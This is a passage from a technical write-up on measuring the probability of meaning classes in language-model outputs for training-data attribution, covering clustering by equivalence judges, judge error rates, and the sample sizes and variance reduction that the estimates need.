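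Comparing each new completion with only one member of each class saves work, and it is harmless if the judge is transitive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not quite transitive, because it makes mistakes and sometimes accepts near-equivalents, so the classes can depend on the order of comparison. They saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the results.

A question from Farquhar and colleagues shows how the problem can arise. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Their judge put these answers in different classes, so the model looked uncertain. A more lenient judge might overlook one missing detail but not two. It would match "1 October 1998" with "October 1998", and "October 1998" with "1998", but not "1 October 1998" with "1998". The table shows what happens to five sampled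 answers under this judge.

| Method | Resulting classes | Share of answers grouped with "1 October 1998" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, "1 October 1998" first | 1 October 1998, 1 Oct 1998, October 1998 / 1998 / 1999 | 3/5 |
| Greedy, "1998" first | 1 October 1998, 1 Oct 1998 / October 1998, 1998 / 1999 | 2/5 |
| Greedy, "October 1998" first | 1 October 1998, 1 Oct 1998, October 1998, 1998 / 1999 | 4/5 |
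| Connected components | 1 October 1998, 1 Oct 1998, October 1998, 1998 / 1999 | 4/5 |
| Spectral clustering, two classes | 1 October 1998, 1 Oct 1998, October 1998, 1998 / 1999 | 4/5 |
| Spectral clustering, three classes | 1 October 1998, 1 Oct 1998, October 1998 / 1998 / 1999 | 3/5 |

The answers and verdicts are the same in every row. Samples arrive in random order, so the greedy method can estimate the probability of this class as 0.4 or 0.8, depending on chance.

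### Connected components and spectral clustering

Grouping answers by connected components removes the dependence on order. The program links every pair of answers that the judge matches, and answers connected by a chain of links form one class. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) chose this method because its judge, a prompted language model, may be intransitive, and *HEDGE* (2025) merges answers to questions about images in the same way. However, the judge must compare every pair, and a single mistaken link can merge two large classes. If the judge wrongly matched "1998" with "1999", all five answers would fall into one class. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, and then needs a separate step to break up the larger clusters.

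Spectral clustering is less sensitive to stray links. In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Liu (2025) treats each verdict as a random draw. The judge answers "same" with one probability for pairs that mean the same thing and with a lower probability for other pairs. The program records the verdicts in a link matrix and subtracts it from a diagonal matrix of each answer's link count to get the graph Laplacian. It then takes the first $K$ eigenvectors, which give each answer $K$ coordinates, and groups answers whose coordinates are close. Answers that share many links end up close together even if a few links are wrong or missing.

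Liu proves that, with a fixed number of classes of similar size, the entropy error caused by misplaced answers shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ answers. The proof assumes that the judge's errors are random. The lenient judge in the example errs systematically, and more samples would not correct that. The method also needs the number of classes $K$, which Liu suggests choosing by cross-validation. For the five answers, the choice of $K$ determines whether a bare "1998" is grouped with the full date, but the link matrix cannot show whether a bare year is good enough for the person asking.

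### Tying a class to a stated meaning

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the classes. If a model names Darwin 70% of the time and Wallace 30%, and retraining reverses the two figures, the entropy is 0.61 both times. Attribution has to count this as a large change, so it needs a class defined the same way before and after retraining, such as the answers that name Darwin.

Clustering each model's samples separately doesn't give a fixed class to compare across models. Someone has to decide which cluster in the new sample corresponds to the old class, and its boundary may have moved. If the first answer sampled from the original model is "October 1998" and the first from the retrained model is "1998", the class containing the full date can shrink from four answers to two even if retraining didn't change the model.

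One remedy is to pool the answers of several models and cluster the pool once. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, where they compare models to find out whether a question is ambiguous. They compute the probability that each model gives to every answer in the pool, including answers that only another model produced. A model may give substantial probability to an answer it didn't happen to sample, so treating that probability as zero would distort the comparison. Pooling would work for a retraining test in which the original and retrained models both exist. But an influence calculation is done before the retrained model exists, and each added model brings new phrasings that could change the classes when the pool is clustered again.

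The alternative is to write the target meaning as one statement, such as "BSkyB launched its digital service in October 1998", and have the judge compare every completion with it. Each verdict then follows a fixed rule that depends only on the completion and the statement, as the derivation of the gradient requires. The order of the samples has no effect, transitivity is no longer needed, and the judge makes $n$ comparisons for $n$ completions. Researchers already grade correctness this way. Vashurin and colleagues, for example, use a language model to check each selected answer against reference answers, and it accepts paraphrases and harmless extra detail.

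Liu rejects measuring variability against a reference statement, arguing that the choice of reference biases the result. This objection has little force for attribution, where the question is about the reference statement itself. The statement's wording still matters, because "in 1998" defines a larger class than "in October 1998", and the two classes can have different influential documents.

The researcher must also choose the direction of entailment. If the completion and the statement have to imply each other, "Charles Darwin, in 1859" doesn't match "Charles Darwin wrote it", because the statement contains no date. Hoche and colleagues measured a related weakness in entailment models. For pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the capital, the average similarity score was 0.29, when identical meaning should score near 1. If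 the completion only has to imply the statement, it can include extra detail. The classes may then overlap, since "Darwin and Wallace" could imply a statement about each man, and their probabilities may add up to more than 1. This overlap is acceptable for attribution, because the gradient formula holds for any fixed set of strings and doesn't need the other classes.

### Two estimates of the class probability

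Once the judge has sorted the samples, there are two common ways to estimate $P(C)$. The first takes the share of draws that fall in the class. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities weren't available at the time. The second adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct sampled strings in the class and divides by the total for all distinct sampled strings.

Suppose the true probabilities for the Darwin question are again 0.20 for "Charles Darwin", 0.20 for "Darwin", 0.30 in total for many rarer Darwin phrasings, and 0.25 for "Alfred Russel Wallace". Ten draws contain each of the two common Darwin answers twice, three different rare phrasings with a probability of 0.01 each, and Wallace three times. Darwin's share of the draws is 0.70, which happens to equal the true probability. The distinct Darwin strings add up to 0.43 and Wallace adds 0.25, so the normalised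 sum for Darwin is 0.43/0.68, or 0.63. This estimate is too low because the sample misses most of the rare Darwin phrasings but includes the only Wallace string. Counting repeated strings each time they occur would lower it further, to 0.53, because common strings would then be weighted by both their frequency in the sample and their probability.

The unnormalised sum of 0.43 is a lower bound on the class probability, as Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) note in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. They combine this bound with the counts by ruling out any class probability below it. This gave an AUROC of 0.72 with two samples per question from an older Llama model answering Google queries, compared with 0.65 for either estimate alone. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also leaves the sum unnormalised, because normalising can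 make a negligible class look dominant. If the only sampled strings have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, normalising turns them into 67% and 33%.

For short answers, McCabe and colleagues found that the share of draws and the normalised sum gave, on average, nearly identical distributions over classes across their models and datasets. The sum did better when a very rare class appeared in a small sample, because one appearance in ten draws gives the class a share of 0.1 even if its string has a probability of only 0.001.

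The normalised sum becomes unreliable for long completions. Two sixty-word refusals can easily have log-probabilities of −58 and −63, which makes the first about 150 times as probable as the second. The class containing the most probable sampled string then gets nearly all of the estimated probability, even if most of the draws belong to another class.

Length normalisation is the usual remedy. It replaces a completion's log-probability with the average per token, so a forty-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 scores 0.8 after exponentiating, instead of 0.00013. These scores are no longer probabilities and can add up to more than 1. For example, a two-token answer with probability 0.2 scores 0.45, and a ten-token answer with probability 0.01 scores 0.63, so the ten-token answer gets more weight even though it is 20 times less likely. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have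 to divide the scores by their total, and they acknowledge that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. It may still help to flag wrong answers, but the result is not an estimate of $P(C)$, and its gradient is not the average of score vectors derived earlier.

Attribution should therefore use the share of draws. This share is correct on average for completions of any length, and averaging score vectors over the same accepted draws, repeats included, weights them correctly. However, the share depends on the sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step and cut off the least likely tail of those. A share computed from such draws estimates the class probability under the restricted sampler, which can differ from the probability under the model whose gradients the attribution uses.

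### Classes that no sample reached

A small sample usually misses some meanings. McCabe and colleagues calculate that, if the frequencies of meanings fall off as word frequencies do, ten samples should miss at least one meaning when there are more than four. As a result, semantic entropy computed from the observed classes is too low on average.

McCabe and colleagues take their correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimate puts the total probability of the unseen classes at about $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of classes seen exactly once in $n$ draws. If ten draws fall into four classes and two of those appear once, the unseen probability is about 0.2, which they convert into an estimate of five classes. They combine this with a second estimate based on the judge's entailment scores, because the Good–Turing formula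 fails when every draw has a different meaning. With ten samples, the corrected entropy was closer to a reference value from 100 samples for all five models on all four datasets. On biomedical questions, the correction cut the squared error by more than half.

Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, fit a distribution of class probabilities using only how many classes appeared once, twice and so on. Ciosek and colleagues use other questions to learn how many meanings to expect. All these methods ignore what the classes mean. They can estimate, for example, that 20% of the probability lies outside the observed answers, but not how much of that 20% belongs to a particular unobserved answer.

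Attribution does not need such corrections if the target class has appeared in the sample, because the share of draws is right on average however many other classes are missing. But a class with probability 0.02 is missing from about 82% of samples of ten. When the target class is missing, its estimated probability is zero, and there are no accepted completions whose score vectors could be averaged. A researcher can write an answer with the target meaning and compute its probability under the model, which gives a lower bound on $P(C)$ and one score vector. However, attributing that answer is fixed-string attribution, so the result includes the wording term.

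## How well equivalence judges agree with people, and what their errors do

The accuracy of an estimate of $P(C)$ depends on the accuracy of the equivalence judge's verdicts. Judges agree well with human labels on short factual answers and much less well on longer or open-ended ones. For attribution, it also matters which completions a judge gets wrong, because some errors leave the ranking of training documents unchanged and others reverse it.

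### Short answers

McCabe and colleagues compared several judges against the same human labels. They had a model write 131 questions with more than one right answer, in the style of "Name a continent on Earth", and sampled 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. One person sorted the answers by meaning. The judges included an entailment classifier, a small model trained to label whether one text implies another, and GPT-4o-mini prompted to make the same decision. Another judge turned each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and grouped answers whose vectors lay within a chosen distance of each other. The table covers the questions whose answers had more than one meaning.

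| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information | Fowlkes–Mallows index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the judge and the person agree about whether the two answers are the same. Normalised mutual information runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the judge's class reveals about the person's class. The Fowlkes–Mallows index combines the share of the judge's matches that the person also made with the share of the person's matches that the judge found. A judge that merges nearly all answers finds nearly all the true matches, which is why this index falls little at a distance of 0.15 while the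 mutual information collapses.

With a well-chosen distance, embeddings do about as well as the other judges, but the right distance isn't known in advance. A more basic weakness is that embeddings struggle to separate similar but distinct concepts, since their training rewards similarity rather than sameness of meaning. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, where they replaced concepts from medical terminologies with listed synonyms so that they knew which pairs matched. An attribution study would often need to separate such concepts, for example Charles Darwin and his grandfather Erasmus.

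Other checks on short answers gave higher figures. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two datasets. Their entailment classifier was right on 92.7% of the trivia samples and about 95% of the samples from conversations about a given passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more common, its accuracy on 100 hand-labelled cases dropped to 61%. At that temperature, many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. A judge validated on clean answers may therefore be unreliable on garbled ones.

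*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a larger entailment classifier was 94% accurate in an audit where Claude 4.5 checked the clusters and people reviewed Claude's verdicts. Most of the errors were false splits, in which the classifier put wordy refusals and statements such as "I am not sure, but..." in different clusters even though they conveyed the same lack of information. Such errors are a concern when attributing a refusal.

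Accuracy on pairs can also overstate the accuracy of the resulting groups. If a judge is right on 95% of pairs and its errors are independent, it gets all ten pairs in a list of five answers right only 60% of the time. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five answers according to how the answers grouped by meaning. The model judge matched the experts' score exactly for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%.

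### Longer and open-ended answers

Long texts tend to match only in part, so whether they are equivalent is often a judgement call. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with a human annotator on 89.3% of 150 pairs of claims. Agreement ranged from 84% to 94% depending on which model had extracted the claims, and was lowest for a model that wrote many long ones. But with 50 pairs per model, this is a difference of only five pairs (42 against 47), which could be chance.

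Accuracy falls below 80% for responses to open-ended prompts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses human verdicts on 1,100 pairs of responses. Two classifiers trained on such verdicts were right on 78% and 79% of 100 held-out pairs. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which did not have that training, did worse.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, tested six judges on 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. Accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o scored 72.7%. Because 29 of the pairs were labelled as not matching, a judge that always answered "no" would have scored 52.7%. Two of the six judges scored exactly that, and one scored less. The best judge, a classifier trained on long texts, got only about three more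 pairs right than GPT-4o.

The three human annotators in that study did not agree closely either. Cohen's kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So some apparent judge error is disagreement about what "the same" means. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 sentence pairs that each had labels from 100 people. The models disagreed with the majority label on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs that divide people, so these rates are higher than on ordinary text. Newer models will probably interpret long answers better, but that can't settle cases on which people are split.

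### The question decides what counts as the same

As with the BSkyB dates, whether a missing detail matters depends on the question. If one completion dates the sinking of the *Titanic* to "1912" and another to "April 1912", the two are equivalent for someone who wants only the year. Liu notes that users can define equivalence according to their needs, and Farquhar and colleagues include the question in the judge's prompt. The entailment classifier that McCabe and colleagues preferred was not given the question. It still matched the human labels well, presumably because most of the answers were a word or two long, but it cannot determine whether a missing month matters without the question.

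Even when the judge sees the question, whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the study's purpose or the reader's expertise. The clustering prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the model to ignore expressions of uncertainty, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" joins the same cluster as the plain statement. That suits a study of what the model answers, but in a study of overconfidence the hedge would be the behaviour of interest. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) treats "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning, which a medieval historian might dispute.

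The judge's instructions are part of the definition of the measurement, and changing them can change which documents are influential even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a model answers "1912" with probability 0.5, "April 1912" with 0.3, "15 April 1912" with 0.1 and "1911" with 0.1. If the instructions require only the year to match, the class for 1912 has probability 0.9. If they also require the month, the class for April 1912 has probability 0.4. A document that repeats the full date could shift probability from "1912" to "April 1912", which would have a large influence on the class for the month and none on the class for the year. A study should publish its instructions, and the people who validate the judge should follow them when labeling answers.

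### When the judge misses members of the class

Errors proper come in two kinds: a judge can miss completions that belong in the class, and it can accept completions that don't. Take misses alone first. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts a completion $y$ that belongs in $C$, and let $\bar r$ be the average of $r(y)$ over the class, weighted by $p(y \mid C)$. The measured probability is $\tilde P = P(C)\,\bar r$, so

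$$\log \tilde P = \log P(C) + \log \bar r$$

If the judge misses every phrasing at the same rate, $\bar r$ is constant and its gradient is zero. A judge that misses a third of the class in this way therefore gives the same gradient of the log-probability as a perfect judge, but leaves fewer accepted samples to estimate it from. The gradient of $P(C)$ itself shrinks by a third. This doesn't matter for a single prompt, but it distorts a sum over prompts if the miss rate differs between them.

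If the rate depends on the phrasing, then $\bar r$ changes whenever the model's preferred phrasings change:

$$\nabla \log \bar r = \frac{1}{\bar r} \sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid C)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid C)$$

The sum contains the gradients of the wording terms. These cancel when the judge gives all phrasings equal weight, but here it gives some more weight than others, so part of the wording effect returns. The earlier example with four completions shows how much this can matter. Its three phrasings $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Document A raises the log-probability of each at a rate of 0.4. Document B raises the log-probability of $a_1$ at a rate of 1 and lowers those of $a_2$ and $a_3$ at the same rate.

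| Judge | $\tilde P$ | Influence of A on $\log \tilde P$ | Influence of B on $\log \tilde P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all three phrasings | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Misses each phrasing a third of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always misses $a_3$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always misses $a_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accepts only $a_1$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The judges in the second and fourth rows both miss a third of the class, but one ranks the documents correctly and the other reverses the order. Overall accuracy can't distinguish them. The judge in the last row accepts only one string, so class attribution becomes fixed-string attribution again.

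Real judges are closer to the uneven case, as the classifier that splits wordy refusals shows. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that a judge with 4 billion parameters differed from one with 235 billion by only 1.4% in accuracy, but was usually stricter and tended to reject the less obvious rewordings. The clearest measurements come from programs that check mathematical answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran four widely used checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. If that checker were the judge, a training document that taught the model to leave out final full stops would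 appear to make the correct answer more likely.

An equivalence judge that gives the same verdict every time it sees the same text will always accept or always miss a given phrasing, so its misses aren't spread evenly across phrasings. These misses distort the attribution unless training documents affect the probabilities of missed and accepted phrasings in the same way. Evaluations against human labels should therefore report the miss rate separately for short answers, long answers, hedged answers and any other style that the training documents might encourage.

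### False acceptances and rare classes

Now let the judge also accept completions from outside the class. If it misses members at a constant rate $m$ and accepts non-members at a constant rate $f$, then

$$\tilde P = (1-m)P(C) + f\,(1-P(C)) = f + (1-m-f)\,P(C)$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards for language models, gives the same linear relation for the reward of a single response. When the class is rare, nearly every completion falls outside it and could be falsely accepted, so a small $f$ can produce most of the measured probability. The table assumes that the judge accepts every completion in the class.

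| True $P(C)$ | False share of $\tilde P$ when $f$ = 1% | False share of $\tilde P$ when $f$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 98% |

If the judge's error rates are constant, they harm attribution less than the table suggests. The gradient of $\tilde P$ is then $(1-m-f)$ times the gradient of $P(C)$, so the documents keep their order for a single prompt as long as the judge accepts members more often than non-members. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for reinforcement learning, where random errors mostly slow training and reverse it only if the judge is worse than chance. With a true probability of 0.01 and a 1% false-acceptance rate, the gradient of the log-probability is about half its correct size. This halves every document's score for that prompt, but a sum of log-probabilities over many prompts would give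 rare answers much less weight than it normally does.

False acceptances seriously distort the attribution when they are concentrated on particular wrong answers. Suppose a model names Charles Darwin with probability 0.01 and Erasmus Darwin with nearly the same probability, and the judge accepts both. The judge's overall false-acceptance rate is still about 1%, but the measured probability is now that of naming either man. Each document's score is the average of its influence on the right and wrong answers, so a biography of Erasmus could rank near the top. One of the programs that Xin tested makes errors of this kind. It tolerates a difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepts every answer that is off by one when the correct number is 10,000 or more, and none when the number is smaller.

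Training experiments also suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, even when the errors are random. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the effect of adding errors to the rewards of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With clean rewards, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 50.6%. Rejecting 10% of the correct answers lowered this to 49.9%, and accepting 10% of the wrong ones lowered it to 48.8%. These differences are small, and each average comes from three runs. The result also may not carry over to attribution, which uses the judge's verdicts only once, whereas training repeats its errors thousands of times.

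A researcher who knows both error rates could solve the linear equation for $P(C)$, but for a rare class the solution depends too heavily on the false-acceptance rate $f$. If the measured probability is 0.02 and the judge misses no matches, an $f$ of 0.5% implies a true probability of 0.015, and an $f$ of 2% implies zero. The researcher would need human labels to tell these rates apart, and a judge that makes no mistakes on 300 non-matching pairs could still have an $f$ of 1%. It is simpler to have a person read the accepted completions. If 20 of 1,000 samples pass the judge, a person can check all 20 in a few minutes and discard the wrong ones. Finding the misses among the other 980 is much more work, so a lenient judge followed by a human check suits rare classes better than a strict judge alone.

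### Judges that return a degree

Some judges return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Wullschleger and colleagues use the geometric mean of the probabilities that each text implies the other. If "in April 1912" implies "in 1912" with probability 0.98 and the reverse holds with probability 0.10, the score is 0.31. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompting a model to say whether two answers to a question are the same, then dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

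Such scores keep information that a verdict discards. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied models that compare the quality of responses. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, 15.2% of the sets of responses produced contradictory verdicts, mostly because of ties. Using the judge's probabilities to break the ties reduced this to 4.4%. These verdicts concerned quality rather than meaning, but borderline cases of equivalence probably cause similar contradictions.

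If the judge is frozen and gives graded scores, the measurement becomes the expected score $\sum_y p(y)J(y)$, where $J(y)$ is the score of completion $y$, and the rest of the attribution method works as before. But the result is no longer the probability of a class, because an expected score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of completions match perfectly or that all of them match to a degree of 0.6. It can be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, so that people accept about 60% of the completions that score 0.6. The cosine similarity of two embeddings usually can't be read this way.

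Graded judges also make both kinds of error. If a judge gives 0.9 to a short answer and 0.6 to a hedged one with the same meaning, the wording effect returns, as it does with uneven misses. Small scores on irrelevant completions add up like false acceptances. For a class with probability 0.01, a judge that gives 0.9 to members and 0.02 to everything else has an expected score of 0.029, and more than two thirds of that comes from outside the class. Setting scores below some threshold to zero removes this contribution.

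### Comparing rankings under several judges

Researchers can repeat the attribution with several judges and see how much the document ranking changes. This tests whether a judge's errors affect the attribution more directly than validation on labelled pairs does. It takes little extra work because the samples and their score vectors stay the same. For each judge, the researcher only has to average the score vectors of the accepted completions again and repeat the later steps. The report could then give the rank correlation between judges and the number of documents that stay in the top 100. In the four-completion example, a judge that misses $a_2$ and one that misses $a_3$ would put documents A and B in opposite orders, so the check would reveal the problem.

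Some of the change in rankings comes from sampling alone. To measure it, the researcher can split the samples in half and compare the rankings that one judge produces from each half. It also helps to vary one thing at a time. The researcher can measure the effect of judging errors by giving different judges the same instructions, and can test how much the answer depends on the definition of the class by giving one judge strict and then lenient instructions. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes a method that could make this second comparison with graded scores. It runs several versions of a model as judges and uses a lower and an upper estimate of equivalence to form narrower and wider classes, and a researcher could attribute both.

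A ranking that changes with the judge is unreliable, but a stable one is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges make the same mistakes. Kohli calculates that the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that leading judges from different providers share errors about as much as Gemini judges do with one another, at least when they compare the quality of responses. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the number of effectively independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. An entailment classifier and a small open model may therefore be more useful additions to this check than another leading model, even if they are less accurate. If every judge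 wrongly rejects hedged answers, the rankings will agree and still be wrong, so a person also needs to read a sample of the completions that all the judges rejected.

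## How many samples the estimate needs

The share of sampled completions that give an answer estimates $P(C)$, and the same samples can estimate its gradient. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw $N$ completions from the model.
2. Have the frozen judge mark those that belong to the class. Call the number of hits $K$.
3. Average the score vectors of the $K$ hits.
4. Multiply this average by the inverse Hessian.
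5. Take the dot product of the result with the training gradient of each candidate document.

In symbols,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y_i \in C} s(y_i), \qquad \hat I(z) = -\,\hat g^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Steps 4 and 5 take no more compute for 70 hits than for one, because the hits' score vectors are averaged first. The average also takes much less memory than 70 separate score vectors, since each vector has as many entries as the model has parameters. A program can compute the average directly as the gradient of the hits' mean log-probability. Splitting the hits into two or more batches and averaging each one separately takes little extra work and shows how noisy the result is.

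### What the average over hits estimates

If $K \geq 1$ of the $N$ draws fall in the class, those $K$ draws are independent samples from $p(y \mid C)$. Their average score vector is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}[s(y) \mid y \in C]$, which is the gradient of $\log P(C)$. Dividing the sum of their score vectors by $N$ instead of $K$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $P(C)$. For a single prompt, the two estimates rank the documents identically because they differ only by the factor $K/N$.

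*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* counts samples without hits as zero and works out what the average over hits then estimates. The result simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \big(1 - (1-P)^N\big)\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

The factor in front is the chance of getting at least one hit. With ten draws, it is 0.999 for an answer with probability 0.5, but only 0.18 for one with probability 0.02. A study that sums $\log P(C)$ over many prompts with ten draws each would therefore give answers that rare less than a fifth of their proper weight. Skipping prompts that get no hits has the same effect on the sum.

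The noise in the estimate depends on the number of hits. A document's estimated influence is the mean of its influences on the sampled phrasings. These influences differ only in their wording terms, so the sampling noise comes from the spread of those terms. If the terms have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.2 with 25 hits and 0.1 with 100.

In the earlier example with four completions, document A's influence is 0.4 whichever phrasing the researcher draws, while document B's is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An estimate from one hit, which is in effect what attributing a single sampled string gives, wrongly ranks B above A half the time. The error rate falls to about 2% with 25 hits.

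No published study seems to measure how much score vectors vary within a meaning class of a real language model. The number of hits an attribution needs is therefore unknown and probably differs from document to document.

### Subtracting a baseline

In reinforcement learning, researchers reduce the noise of the score-function estimator by subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every outcome:

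$$\nabla P(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\} - b)\, s(y)\big]$$

Subtracting $b$ leaves the expected value unchanged because score vectors average to zero over all completions. A natural choice for $b$ is the probability of the class, $P$. A hit has weight $1-P$ and a miss has weight $-P$, so misses contribute information too. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the baseline for each sample is the average outcome of the other samples. Leaving out the sample itself keeps the estimate unbiased. Including it would multiply the estimate by $1 - 1/N$, which doesn't affect the ranking for one prompt.

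This argument does not carry over directly to the average over hits, because the divisor $K$ depends on every draw. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead subtracts the average score vector of all $N$ draws, which has expected value zero. In its experiments this generally reduced the noise, especially with few draws, but there is no proof that it always does. If the researcher also discards sets of draws that contain no hits, the subtraction introduces a small bias. For example, with ten draws and an answer of probability 0.02, the estimate is about 9% too small.

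Subtracting a baseline helps most when the answer is common. Suppose an answer has probability 0.9 and we draw 100 completions. Suppose also that a document's influences on individual completions have a standard deviation of 1 both inside and outside the class, and that the two means differ by 1. The document's influence on $\log P(C)$ is then 0.1. Averaging over the hits alone gives a standard error of about 0.105, which is about as large as the influence. Subtracting the average over all draws reduces the standard error to about 0.045. For an answer with probability 0.01, the same subtraction lowers the variance by only about 1%.

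### Double weighting and truncation

The exact gradient weights each phrasing by its probability, and sampling from the model already does this by drawing likelier phrasings more often. Multiplying each sampled score vector by $p(y)$ would count the probability twice, as it would in the estimate of $P(C)$, and so weight each phrasing by the square of its probability. Suppose the Darwin class consists of "Charles Darwin" and "Darwin", with probability 0.20 each, and thirty rarer phrasings with probability 0.01 each. The rare phrasings hold 43% of the class probability, but double weighting gives them less than 4% of the weight.

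Another mistake is to treat the distinct sampled strings as the whole class. Tan and colleagues, for example, sample ten solution steps and define the probability of a class as the sum over the sampled steps that belong to it. If $S$ is the set of distinct sampled strings in the class, the researcher is really measuring

$$\log P(S) = \log P(C) + \log P(S \mid C)$$

The extra term is a wording term for a group of strings. In the Darwin example, suppose a sample includes the two common phrasings and three rare ones. Their probabilities sum to 0.43, while the answer's true probability is 0.70. A document that moves 0.05 of probability to "Darwin" from rare phrasings outside the sample doesn't change how often the model gives the answer, but it raises the truncated sum from 0.43 to 0.48 and the sum's logarithm by 0.11.

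Truncation can still be less noisy than counting. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) illustrates this with four strings of probability 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45, which form two classes. An estimator that uses the strings' known probabilities had more bias than counting with few samples, but its variance fell much faster. Twenty draws include all four strings about 84% of the time, and adding up the probabilities within each class then gives that class's exact probability. This could work for one-word answers, but a class of sixty-word refusals has far too many members for a sample to cover.

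Sampling without repeats includes rare strings more often than their probabilities suggest, but this bias can be corrected. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) derives an unbiased gradient estimate by weighting the distinct samples to compensate. The method is useful when ordinary sampling would return the same string, such as "Charles Darwin", again and again. It helps little with long answers, because ordinary draws of those almost never repeat.

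### What it costs to find rare answers

Research on memorised text provides the clearest figures for how many samples are needed. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, and researchers usually test whether the reproduction is exact. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) instead give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and add up the probabilities of all 50-token continuations within five edits of the true one, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a token. This sum has the same form as a class probability, with edit distance in place of the equivalence judge.

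For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model produced the exact text with probability 0.1431. Two slightly different continuations had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so one was more likely than the exact text, and the three together had a probability of 0.3579. A wider search found near matches with a total probability of at least 0.716, five times that of the exact text. Similarly, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the exact text accounted for about 28% of the near-verbatim probability in the median extractable passage.

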